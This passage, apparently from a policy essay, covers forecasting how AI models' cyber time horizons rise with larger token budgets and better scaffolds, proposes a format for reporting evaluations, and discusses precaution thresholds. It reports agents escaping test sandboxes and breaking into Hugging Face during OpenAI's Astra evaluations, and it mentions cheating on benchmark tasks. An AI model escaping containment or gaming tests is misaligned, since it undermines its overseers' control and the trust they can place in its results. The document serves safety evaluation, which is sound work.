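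Most of the uncertainty comes from the slope, and an intermediate test could reduce it. Suppose the evaluator had instead tested the model at 10 million tokens and found a horizon of 2.4 hours, as the slope predicts. The forecast would then cover only 2.32 doublings of the budget. With the same launch error, the 80% interval would narrow to 3.7–11.0 hours, and the chance of exceeding 8 hours would fall to about 30%. AISI is developing methods to forecast high-budget performance from lower-budget runs.

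### Changing the assumptions

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Central forecast (hours) | 80% interval (hours) | Chance of exceeding 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | 3.1 to 13.3 | 35% |
| Launch error of 0.73 doublings | 6.4 | 2.7 to 15.3 | 37% |
| Slope of 0.8 | 11.0 | 5.3 to 22.7 | 71% |
| No gain above 10 million tokens | 2.4 | 1.4 to 4.0 | 0.1% |
| Better scaffold | 9.1 | 4.2 to 19.7 | 58% |
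| 500 million tokens, same slope | 26.7 | 8.8 to 81 | 92% |
| 500 million tokens, half the slope above 50 million | 13.1 | 5.3 to 32.6 | 76% |

A larger launch error makes little difference to the 35%, but a higher slope doubles it. The next generation of models may have a higher slope, because AISI's trend in cyber horizons is about 60% steeper at the larger budget. If the horizon doubles 2.4 times a year under the low cap, the steeper trend adds another 1.44 doublings a year. Dividing that by the 4.32 doublings between the two budgets gives a rise in slope of about 0.33 a year. A model released six months after AISI's newest could then have a slope of about 0.8. This estimate relies on a trend fitted to a few models, but it shows that last year's slope could be badly out of date.

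The forecast would be far too high if the model stopped improving at 10 million tokens. A recent model is unlikely to stop there on tasks like these, since scores on AISI's capture-the-flag challenges were still rising at 50 million tokens. Older models are more likely to stop early. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* stopped improving earlier than most of the later ones.

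A forecaster who isn't sure can combine the two cases. If there is a 25% chance that the model stops improving at 10 million tokens, the chance of exceeding 8 hours is

$$0.75 \times 35\% + 0.25 \times 0.1\% \approx 26\%$$

A model can still be improving when its score rises only slightly, because it may have few tasks left to solve. In *CryptanalysisBench*, giving Mythos 5 eight times as long raised its successes on one group of tasks from 42 to 47 out of 49, so it solved five of the seven tasks it had left. The benchmark also includes full-strength encryption schemes that nobody knows how to break within a practical budget, and more time doesn't help with those. An evaluator therefore needs to look at the remaining failures as well as how quickly the score rises with extra time.

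The row for a better scaffold adds 0.5 doublings, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Both numbers are guesses. The added 0.5 doublings make the horizon about 1.4 times as long on average. The Project Euler study found that agent software could substantially extend the horizon of an unchanged model, but its tasks are mathematical and the gain may not carry over to hacking.

Adding a scaffold allowance to a budget allowance can also count the same improvement twice. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a study of the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, finds that differences between scaffolds mostly reflect the time budget. A slower scaffold scores lower at a fixed time limit but catches up given more time. If a new scaffold helps mainly by using fewer tokens, its advantage at 2.5 million tokens will shrink at 50 million. The scaffold allowance should therefore come from comparing scaffolds at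 the larger budget.

The last two rows use larger token budgets than those used to estimate the slope. The central forecast is 27 hours if the slope stays the same and 13 hours if it halves above 50 million tokens. There is evidence for both steady and declining gains. AISI reports steady gains on its own cyber ranges up to 100 million tokens. It also cites MirrorCode, an Epoch AI test in which models rebuild existing software from scratch. One recent model used up to a billion tokens on that test to make progress that earlier models could not.

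By contrast, the agents in *When Agents Slow Down* gained less from each doubling of the token budget as it grew. The study gave each of four agent systems a target of 100 million tokens on fourteen open-ended problems, and resumed the session if an agent stopped early. Its token counts include text the model had already processed and stored. Counting only new text would shift the curves sideways on a logarithmic scale without changing their shape. A forecaster can therefore use either count, as long as the launch and later budgets are measured the same way.

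### Checking forecasts against retests

An evaluator with several retested models can test the method by leaving out one model at a time. The evaluator estimates the slope from the other models, forecasts the omitted model's later horizon from its launch score, and compares the forecast with the retest.

For model $i$, let $f_i$ be the forecast, $l_i$ and $u_i$ the ends of its 80% interval and $a_i$ the measured result, all as logarithms to base 2. For $n$ models, the average error, or bias, and the average width of the intervals are

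$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (a_i - f_i) \qquad \text{width} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (u_i - l_i)$$

A positive bias means the forecasts are too low on average. Coverage is the share of results that fall inside their intervals, and should be close to 80%. Forecasts with narrower intervals are sharper. Coverage alone isn't enough, because an interval from one minute to one year would include every result but be useless to a regulator.

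An interval score combines coverage and sharpness. For an 80% interval, the score is the interval's width plus ten times the distance by which the result falls outside it. Lower scores are better. The interval in the example is 2.1 doublings wide, so the forecast would score 2.1 if the result were 10 hours, which is inside the interval. A result of 20 hours would be about 0.6 doublings above the interval, and the forecast would score about 8.

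The range from 3.1 to 13.3 hours is for the model's true horizon at 50 million tokens. A forecast of the retest result also has to allow for error in the retest. If that error is independent and also 0.5 doublings, an 80% predictive interval for the measured result runs from 2.7 to 15.0 hours. The interval can be narrower if both tests use the same tasks, because they will share some errors.

The published results are too few for this check. AISI's first result predicts that a 2-hour horizon will rise to 12 hours, but it rose to 14. Its second result predicts that a 40-minute horizon will rise to 4.7 hours, but it rose to 4. The errors are +0.22 and −0.22 doublings, so the bias is zero. But with only two results covering the same change in budget, the bias would be zero whatever the horizons were.

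The Lyptus result is a slightly better test because it did not contribute to the slope of 0.62. The slope predicts a horizon of 8.4 hours, and the reported horizon is 10.5 hours. The reported figure is well within the 80% interval, but the comparison mixes different tasks, 50% horizons and second attempts.

Even three results inside their intervals would be weak evidence that the intervals are well calibrated. A forecaster whose "80%" intervals had only a 50% chance of containing each result would still get all three right one time in eight. Measuring coverage to within about 10 percentage points would take around 60 independent retests. AISI's figures also show how different caps affect a model's score, but give no evidence about what happens when someone tests the same weights months later. The example therefore shows how to do the calculation, but does not establish that the interval has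 an 80% chance of containing the later result.

Leaving out one model at a time also allows some hindsight, since models from 2026 help to forecast a retest from 2025. A stricter test uses only results available on the forecast date. Models from the same developer may also have similar slopes, so it is safer to leave them out together.

### Forecasts made in 2025

Pimpale and colleagues used the stricter test for their forecasting methods. They sorted 38 language models into four groups by release date, fitted each method to the earlier groups and predicted the scores of the best models in the next one. The method they chose uses a straight line to predict a model's Chatbot Arena rating from its release date, then an S-shaped curve to predict its benchmark score from that rating. Its typical error was 9.5 percentage points. But some test periods lasted only two months, so they gave little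 evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

They made separate forecasts for weak and strong elicitation. The weak forecasts used only results from their own simple scaffold, while the strong ones added the best results from public leaderboards.

| Benchmark | Elicitation | Forecast for January 2026 | Forecast date for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Weak | 54% | January 2028 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Strong | 87% | March 2026 |
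| Cybench | Weak | 55% | June 2027 |
| Cybench | Strong | 66% | December 2026 |

The strong forecast for SWE-bench Verified was somewhat too high. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, about six points below the strong forecast for January but far above the weak one.

Both forecasts for Cybench were too low. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tested a range of models in July 2026, and GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of the challenges in the benchmark's hard variant. The forecasting method assumes that the log-odds of success rise linearly over time, so the figures in the table imply a July success rate of about 71% with weak elicitation and 82% with strong. Under the strong forecast, models would not have reached 94% until about April 2027, nine months later. The result is still consistent with the 95% interval for when models would reach 90%, which ran from April 2026 to April 2029.

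Part of the gap may come from different test conditions. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because they did not account for models using more computation per task. In *Beyond Success Rate*, DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 86.4% of the challenges with a budget of $2.10, but only 76.1% when the researchers replayed the same runs with a cap of $0.80. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model, says that a Cybench score without a stated budget "measures the budget as much as the model". Contamination may also have helped the newer models.

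Refusals, by contrast, can lower a score. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 9.4% in the same tests because it refused 90.6% of the attempts, though it solved every challenge it agreed to try. That score would have made the 2025 forecasts look much too high.

Progress in hacking also sped up. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and compares new models with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

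Their forecast for RE-Bench, a test of machine learning research, shows why sharpness matters. They expected models to match human experts around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. An interval of almost eight years is likely to contain the true date, but it is too wide to help much with decisions in 2026.

Pimpale and colleagues forecast the score of the best model of January 2026, which did not exist when they wrote. Their errors are therefore weak evidence of how much older models' scores would be revised. The later results don't show, for example, what Claude 3.5 Sonnet would score on SWE-bench Verified with the scaffolds and budgets of 2026. Finding out would require retesting the 17 models that Pimpale and colleagues ran, or as many as are still available.

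## How to report an evaluation result as a forecast

Nobody can score a forecast that lacks a number and a date. In December 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could break into Zero Energy, the hardest simulated corporate network AISI had built. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026), AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer". That expectation was wrong, but because it didn't include a date, a success rate or a token budget, nobody can measure the error or use it to improve the next forecast.

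Statistical agencies have spent decades publishing numbers that they expect to change, and evaluators could copy much of what they do.

### How economists publish figures that will change

The BEA announces its release dates in advance, which makes it hard to hold back an unwelcome revision quietly. It also publishes studies of its past revisions. Someone reading a first growth figure can therefore find out when it will be revised and by how much such figures usually change.

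The Bank of England has charted economic growth as a fan of shaded bands. If the same economic conditions occurred 100 times, its policy committee would expect growth to fall in the darkest, central band 30 times and inside the fan 90 times. In 2007 the Bank extended the fan to quarters that had already ended, because Britain's statistical office was still likely to revise their growth figures. For those quarters, the bands show where the committee thinks the revised figures will settle, so the current official figure can be far from the middle of the fan. A chart of an AI model's capability could work the same way, with a fan that is already wide on the day of release.

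Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting in 2024. He recommended replacing its fan charts, which he thought told the public little, with alternative scenarios. For an AI evaluation, a sentence on why the score may rise is probably as useful as the interval.

Economists also keep old figures after newer ones replace them. Croushore began building an archive of American data in the mid-1990s and, with Tom Stark, put it online in 1999. Each column holds the figures as they stood on one date, and each row follows one quarter through its revisions. This extract gives real US output in billions of dollars:

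| Quarter | As of Nov 1965 | As of Feb 1966 | As of May 1966 | As of Feb 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 1965 | 609.1 | 613.0 | 613.0 | 3,214.1 |
| Q4 1965 | – | 621.7 | 624.4 | 3,291.8 |
| Q1 1966 | – | – | 633.8 | 3,372.3 |

The large jump in the last column mostly reflects a new base year for prices, so it can't be used to judge how well anyone measured the economy. Growth rates are easier to compare. Growth for the last quarter of 1965 was 1.4% in the February 1966 figures, 1.9% in the May figures and 2.4% in the 2008 figures. An archive of AI evaluations would contain jumps like the one in the last column whenever an evaluator changed its tasks, and users would need labels to tell them from real revisions.

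An archive also protects forecasters from hindsight bias. Croushore describes work by Diebold and Rudebusch on the US index of leading indicators, which seems to predict past recessions very well but was built to explain them. Diebold and Rudebusch went back to the figures available at the time and found that the index's record was very poor. A rule for forecasting AI revisions could fail in the same way, and nobody would notice without the original launch scores.

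Croushore warns that many such archives are abandoned when the researcher who built them moves on to another topic. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia supports his archive.

Good archives don't help someone who reads only the headline. The economist Charles Manski argued in 2015 that American agencies report official statistics with much more certainty than the data justify. They publish a single number for growth, household income or unemployment, and users must either take it at face value or guess how wrong it might be. Some of the uncertainty shrinks as more data arrive, but some is permanent, for instance because many households don't answer surveys. He also pointed to uncertainty about what a statistic means, even when the agency has measured it well.

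Later tests with larger budgets will resolve some of the uncertainty in a launch score, but they won't make up for a test set with too few long tasks. They also won't show whether a model that can break into a simulated network could break into a real one.

An agency that admits doubt may lose less of the public's trust than it fears. In experiments published in 2020, van der Bles and colleagues found that trust fell only slightly when people learned that a figure was uncertain. Most of the loss came from vague verbal warnings, and a numerical range reduced trust less.

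### What developers and evaluators report now

Some evaluators already publish much of what a forecaster needs. In November 2025, METR reported a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, the most it had ever used, and plotted the horizon against tokens spent, which showed a modest gain beyond 5 million tokens.

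METR also published how its estimate changed under different methods. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised the horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes, and counting cheating as success raised it to 3 hours 50 minutes. In OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, the estimated horizon was under an hour, although METR couldn't run that scaffold on exactly the same tasks.

The 95% interval implies a standard error of about 0.57 doublings, close to the 0.5 assumed in the worked example. But METR notes that errors in different models' horizons are highly correlated, because much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. Errors in two tests of one model should be highly correlated for the same reason. If the tasks don't change between tests, the revision can therefore be estimated much more precisely than either horizon, and evaluators should report a separate interval for it.

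In its elicitation, METR relied partly on OpenAI's statement that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to drastically improve performance. METR had not verified this. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to review and approve the report before publication.

METR also forecast a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, combining its uncertainty about the horizon with its uncertainty about how fast OpenAI's models were improving. The forecast assumes no sudden break in the trend, and it concerns the models OpenAI might build next, not what GPT-5.1-Codex-Max itself would achieve in a later test. As an upper bound, it suits METR's purpose of ruling out danger but doesn't provide a central estimate.

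METR's public list of time horizons is the closest thing to an archive of vintages. METR keeps both its original series, from March 2025, and a newer one that uses more tasks. It also publishes its raw data, its code, and a dated log of additions and corrections. New results appear whenever they are ready, so the list has no release schedule like the BEA's.

The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the Zero Energy test, so the results don't describe what the public versions would do. The network's designers had not planted a way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can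 GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

With only 12 runs, the true success rate could still be well below 100%. Thesis9 also mentions a setup error that gave the model a head start, and correcting it could lower the score. Evaluators who know of a fault should say whether it probably raised or lowered the result.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security company Irregular on an earlier OpenAI model, gives an average success rate of 59% on one set of tasks, but for another set it gives the number of challenges the model solved at least once, 20 out of 22. Readers can't compare these results without knowing the number of attempts. For its hardest tests, Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with an older model on the same snapshot of the benchmark, which prevents a change in the tasks from being mistaken for a change in ability.

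Developers publish their own results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, has a change log and groups many of its tests by the danger level they help to assess. The earlier card for GPT-6 Astra shows why a log is useful. On 22 September, less than three weeks after the card's date, OpenAI revised the model's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the original evaluation. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 needed a correction after two days because it had given the effort setting for Fable 5's best result on one benchmark as "max" instead of "high".

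These corrections fix mistakes in testing or reporting. A change log would be more useful to forecasters if it distinguished them from gains due to better methods.

The card for Anthropic's newest models, from November 2026, contains clues about a later revision but no forecast. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the card's account of an exercise in which participants worked on scientific problems with Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model. No submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Teams also reported significant problems with the software around the model, but Anthropic thought these problems did not necessarily reflect the model's ability.

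Better software might fix those problems within months, so the result probably understates, by an unknown amount, what the same teams could do with the same weights. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model had not reached the next biological danger threshold, but complained that readers need to know what higher number would have counted as reaching it.

A system card could include a forecast of later capability scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) already has a section on forecasting misaligned behaviour, which uses a simulation based on internal use of the company's coding agent.

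### A specimen report

The following format is a new proposal. The specimen describes an invented model, and all its numbers are invented too.

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Measured score and conditions | 80% time horizon of 2.4 hours (95% interval 1.2 to 4.7) on 150 private cyber tasks. Six attempts per task, each with up to 10 million tokens of input, output and reasoning. ReAct scaffold, chosen from four on separate tasks. Safeguards off. Tested 11–22 January 2027. |
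| Capability curve | 1.0 hour at 2.5 million tokens, 1.5 hours at 5 million, 2.4 hours at 10 million. Still rising. |
| Target | The same weights on the same tasks in January 2028, for a criminal group with public scaffolds and 50 million tokens per attempt. |
| Forecast | 9 hours, with an 80% predictive interval from 4 to 19. This multiplies the measured score by 2.7 for the larger budget and 1.4 for better scaffolds. |
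| Past record | Six earlier models, each retested after a year. Horizons were 1.5 to 4.8 times as long as at launch. Five results fell inside their 80% intervals and one above. |
| Next retest | 19 July 2027, then 17 January 2028. Results published whatever they are. |

The interval comes from the same method as the worked example, with the same assumed errors, and allows for luck in the retest.

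The evaluator should check the end of the capability curve before calling it rising or flat. METR found that some models' scores jumped at the very end of a run because the software had reminded them to submit an answer before their tokens ran out, so that jump isn't evidence that a larger budget would help. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* points out that a curve can also flatten because a limit on time or turns stops the model well before it runs out of useful things to do. The same paper recommends publishing the whole curve, because scores at high budgets are informative about well-funded attackers and scores at low budgets are informative about everyone else.

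The target line has to name the version of the model as well as the user. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while organisations must apply for Mythos. A forecast for ordinary customers would need a test with Fable's safeguards on and a separate estimate of how often people will get around them. The specimen assumes that the criminal group has a version that doesn't refuse.

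The forecast also covers performance on a fixed set of tasks, which may differ from performance in the real world. METR treats its benchmark results as rough upper bounds on real-world ability, because agents that solve hour-long programming tasks still make disastrous mistakes in messier settings. A rising forecast doesn't remove that gap. The retest can check only the forecast of benchmark performance, with evaluators taking the place of the criminals.

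The past record needs to include every retest. The six in the specimen are still too few to show that the intervals are well calibrated.

### Why both numbers have to appear

A statistical agency has to choose between publishing its sample result and publishing its best forecast, but an evaluator can report both. The specimen gives the factors that connect them:

$$2.4 \text{ hours} \times 2.7 \times 1.4 \approx 9 \text{ hours}$$

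A reader who disagrees with one of the factors can remove it. For example, someone who thinks that better scaffolds mainly save tokens, and so add little at 50 million tokens, would drop the factor of 1.4 and get 6.5 hours. A reader worried about a foreign government would keep the measured score and use a larger budget.

If the evaluator published only the forecast of 9 hours, a regulator who had heard that launch scores are usually too low might raise the figure again. Future researchers would also lack the original measurement, which they need to calculate how much the score changed. Subtracting the old forecast from a later score gives only the forecast's error.

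One number is a measurement and the other depends partly on guesses. Printing them on separate lines keeps readers from confusing them.

### Objections to publishing a forecast

The specimen's central forecast is more precise than its limited evidence supports, which is why it is rounded to a whole hour and has such a wide interval. But without a forecast, readers will treat 2.4 hours as what the model can do. That amounts to forecasting no revision, which the evidence on token budgets makes the least plausible forecast for a curve that is still rising.

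The complaint is stronger for biology, where a result may depend on human teams and there are few or no comparable retests. Instead of inventing an interval, a biology evaluator would do better to write that the score is likely to rise by an unknown amount and explain why.

A developer that never wanted to be wrong could also forecast a very wide interval, such as a horizon between 1 and 80 hours. The interval score, where lower is better, discourages this. That forecast is 6.3 doublings wide and would score at least 6.3 every time, while the specimen's forecast would average about 3 if its assumptions are right. A table of average scores would soon show which developers were hedging.

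"Soon" could still mean several years, since each forecast takes a year to check. Meanwhile, a developer whose model is close to a danger threshold has a reason to publish a low central forecast. The best protection is probably to have an outside group make the forecast. If the measured score and the curve are public, the group can apply one formula to every developer's models and publish the results beside the developers' own.

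Retests also take money and time. AISI paid roughly $10 on average for each cyber attempt capped at 50 million tokens. At that price, the tokens for a retest of 1,000 attempts would cost about $10,000. Staff time would probably cost more. METR already can't test every notable new model, so each retest may delay the first test of a more capable one.

This is a good argument against retesting everything. Evaluators could instead pick a few models at random at launch and commit to retesting those. Random selection would also stop them from retesting only the models that seem likely to produce a dramatic result. Developers would need to keep the chosen models' weights available, including those of the versions without safeguards.

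Publishing the details could help attackers. If a report named the scaffold that tripled a model's success at hacking, criminals would know which one to use. But the format doesn't require the prompts or the code, and an evaluator could describe the scaffold in general terms. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) addresses a similar problem. It proposes that when security rules out full publication, companies should give detailed methods and results to government bodies such as AI safety institutes, and tell the public at least whether the model crossed a stated threshold.

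They also found that companies often withheld far more than security required. Meta publicly described its chemical, biological and nuclear tests of Llama 3.1 in a single sentence, which didn't make clear whether it had tested the model with or without safeguards. Some redaction is reasonable, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on the scope of its redactions. A developer that redacts a forecast could still publish the width of the forecast interval and, after the retest, whether the result fell inside the interval. Outsiders could then judge the forecaster's record without learning the method, though they would have to trust whoever checked the result.

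The most serious alternative is to test more thoroughly at launch and report the result unadjusted. A larger budget is better than a correction for a small one, just as the Federal Reserve did better to change how it compiled industrial production than to let users adjust the figures. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows that this can work. METR used a very generous budget, found little gain beyond 5 million tokens, and tried other scaffolds, which seemed to do worse. Multiplying that result by 2.7 to account for a larger budget would have made it less accurate.

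Evaluators should therefore spend their money on harder testing first. This reduces the correction, which would appear in the format as a flat curve and a budget factor close to 1. A developer that wanted a lower and narrower forecast for the invented model could start by paying for the runs at 50 million tokens. But a launch team can't try a scaffold that nobody has written, often has only weeks before the release, and may run out of hard tasks, as AISI did with Zero Energy.

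## How to act on the forecast when a danger threshold is near

In the worked correction, an invented model had a measured horizon of 1 hour and a central forecast of 6.4 hours with a larger token budget. The same forecast gave a 35% chance that the true horizon is above 8 hours. A regulator who worries about horizons above 8 hours might overlook that chance and approve the release if they looked only at the central forecast.

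Even an unbiased forecast is too low about half the time, so a model with a central forecast just under the 8-hour threshold has almost a 50% chance of being over it. That risk would be acceptable if missing a dangerous model were no worse than delaying a harmless one.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a precaution costs $C$ whether or not the model turns out to be over the threshold. If the model is over it, the precaution avoids a loss of $L$. With a chance $p$ of being over, doing nothing has an expected loss of $pL$, so the precaution is worth taking when

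$$pL > C, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

The standard illustration is a farmer deciding whether to cover an orchard. If covering it costs $1,000 and a frost would destroy $10,000 of fruit, the farmer should cover it whenever the chance of frost is above 10%. The rule saves money even if there is no frost on most of those nights.

For an AI model, $L$ is much smaller than the damage from the worst possible attack. Suppose a disaster would cost 1,000 units, a model over the threshold raises its probability by 5 percentage points, and the precaution removes half of that extra risk. Then

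$$L = 1{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 0.5 = 25$$

A precaution that costs 2.5 units is worth taking at a 10% chance. If the model raised the probability of disaster by only 1 percentage point, $L$ would be 5 and the same precaution would be worth taking only at a 50% chance or higher.

Each precaution has its own ratio. Keeping logs of suspicious requests is cheap, so a developer could justify it at a 1% chance that the model crosses the danger threshold, while a six-month delay might need a 30% chance.

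### From a 10% chance to a 36-minute trigger

If the regulator decides that a 10% chance of an 8-hour horizon justifies precautions, it must then find the launch score at which the chance reaches 10%.

The central forecast adds 2.68 doublings to the launch horizon, with a standard deviation of 0.82. On a bell curve, 10% of outcomes lie more than 1.28 standard deviations above the middle. Eight hours is 3 doublings above one hour, so the trigger $x$, in hours, satisfies

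$$\log_2 x + 2.68 + 1.28 \times 0.82 = 3$$

This gives $\log_2 x \approx -0.73$ and $x \approx 0.60$ hours, or about 36 minutes. A model at the trigger has a central forecast of 3.9 hours, about half the threshold.

| Chance that justifies precautions | Trigger at 2.5 million tokens |
|---|---|
| 50% | 75 minutes |
| 25% | 51 minutes |
| 10% | 36 minutes |
| 5% | 29 minutes |
| 1% | 20 minutes |

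For the two AISI results behind the budget slope, the 10% rule would have correctly flagged the model whose horizon rose from 2 hours to 14 and raised a false alarm about the one whose horizon rose from 40 minutes to 4 hours. This isn't an independent test, since the forecast is based on those same results.

False alarms are unavoidable with a 10% rule. If the forecast is well calibrated, nine out of ten models exactly at the trigger are below the threshold.

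Better information reduces false alarms without raising the chance that a dangerous model gets through. Testing at 10 million tokens reduces the total error to 0.61 doublings, and the trigger is then a measured horizon of 1.7 hours at that budget. The table gives each trigger as a central forecast at 50 million tokens so that the margins are comparable.

| What the evaluator has measured | Central forecast that triggers precautions |
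|---|---|
| Horizon at 2.5 million tokens | 3.9 hours |
| Horizon at 10 million tokens | 4.7 hours |
| Horizon at 50 million tokens | 5.1 hours |
| Horizon at 50 million tokens, with half the measurement error | 6.4 hours |

A developer who thinks the margin is too wide can narrow it by running a large retest. The tokens would cost about $10,000, which is probably far less than the cost of delaying a commercial model.

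The trigger depends heavily on the assumptions in the forecast. It falls from 36 minutes to 21 if the slope is 0.8 instead of 0.62. If the slope stays at 0.62, adding the worked example's allowance for better scaffolds lowers the trigger to 24 minutes. The smallest probabilities are the least reliable, because they depend on the far tail of a bell curve that nobody has checked against retests.

### OpenAI's decision on Astra

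In August 2026, OpenAI had to make a decision like this about Astra, a model it was still developing. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. According to *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026), a model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from only a general goal. OpenAI had put every earlier model at a lower level.

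OpenAI took precautions before it knew whether Astra had reached the danger threshold. It isolated its test environments, limited the model's access to networks and tools, and monitored every run in which the model worked as an agent. It also halted any work on Astra that did not meet these controls. OpenAI's own framework required the slowdown, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

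On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold. The precautions were therefore not a false alarm, although one case can't show how often such alarms would be right. "Cannot rule out" also doesn't specify a probability, so OpenAI might have acted at a 2% chance or a 40% chance, which would imply very different views of $C/L$.

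The new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI acknowledged that restricting Astra's cyber abilities would also block some legitimate work by organisations trying to fix their own weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

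Some of the danger arose during testing, before any release. In the three weeks before the August announcement, agents in OpenAI's evaluations escaped their test environments at least three times, and once broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had lowered the agents' safeguards for testing, and Axios reports that Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack. A developer using the cost-loss rule should therefore apply it before the most aggressive elicitation begins, using scores from cheaper tests or from the previous model.

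### What safety frameworks require

Several developers have published frameworks that link dangerous capabilities to precautions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists seven companies whose policies cover elicitation and nine whose policies cover how often to evaluate. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are in both groups.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for a sixfold buffer between current models and a dangerous capability, measured by how much the company would have to scale up a model to reach it. It also called for spending 1% of compute on elicitation. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced both rules with requirements that evaluators match the efforts of likely attackers and informally estimate how further scaling and research would change the results. The company explained that the science of evaluations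 was not mature enough to support a precise buffer.

Experience with the old rules contributed to the change. Anthropic (2026) reports that some evaluations had not used basic techniques, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning or picking the best of several answers, and that tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. It judged the risk from these gaps to be low. It also lengthened the maximum interval between evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led to rushed elicitation. Any retesting schedule involves this trade-off, since frequent weak tests can miss more than occasional thorough ones.

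Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Under the policy, the company publishes a risk report on all its publicly deployed models every three to six months. The reports must include evaluation results and plans for monitoring risks, so they would be a natural place to publish retests. But the policy sets no numerical margin and no schedule for retesting old models with new methods.

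One of Anthropic's thresholds uses a forecast. The company treats AI progress as dramatically accelerated if it observes or *expects* a doubling in the rate of progress that is plausibly due to automated research. A company could write a similar rule for hacking or biology, and act when it expects weights it has already trained to cross a threshold within a year.

Google DeepMind uses critical capability levels, at which a model could pose severe risks without further safeguards. In a post on the September 2025 update to its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind (2025) describes early-warning evaluations and says it applies safeguards before a model reaches these levels, which in practice creates a margin. Version 3.1 of the framework, published in April (Google DeepMind, 2026), added "tracked capability levels" in some areas.

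OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was rewriting it by August 2026, after the Astra results. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate governance framework (OpenAI, 2026) that explains how its practices fit California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice. The Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

The EU code comes closest to requiring a forecast of revisions. Its safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, calls for developers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for uncertainties such as under-elicitation, capability gains after the assessment, and the accuracy of similar past assessments. The code doesn't set the size of the margin, so each developer has to justify its own. A published record of forecasts and retests would be the obvious evidence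 for the size it chooses.

### Releases that can be reversed and releases that can't

The size of the margin should also depend on whether the developer can reverse the release. If a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can retest it, tighten its safeguards or withdraw it, but nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public.

Redwood Research's advice to rerun evaluations as methods advance depends on this difference. In a "stationary" deployment, where the model and the conditions of its use stay fixed, sufficiently skilled testers can put an upper limit on the danger from human attackers. Real deployments aren't stationary, because methods improve, but a developer can treat one as a series of short stationary periods and repeat the tests at the start of each. Each round of tests then needs only enough margin to cover what attackers might learn before the next.

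The worked example can put rough numbers on this. Suppose better methods add 0.5 doublings to the horizon each year, with a standard deviation of 0.3 doublings for each year of the forecast. Both figures are guesses. With the same 10% rule and the same token budget, the trigger would be:

| Period the forecast has to cover | Trigger at 2.5 million tokens |
|---|---|
| 6 months, until a retest of a hosted model | 30 minutes |
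| 1 year | 24 minutes |
| 3 years of use after the weights are public | 9 minutes |

The three-year assumption favours publication, because people may use the weights for longer. Cheaper tokens would also let them use larger budgets.

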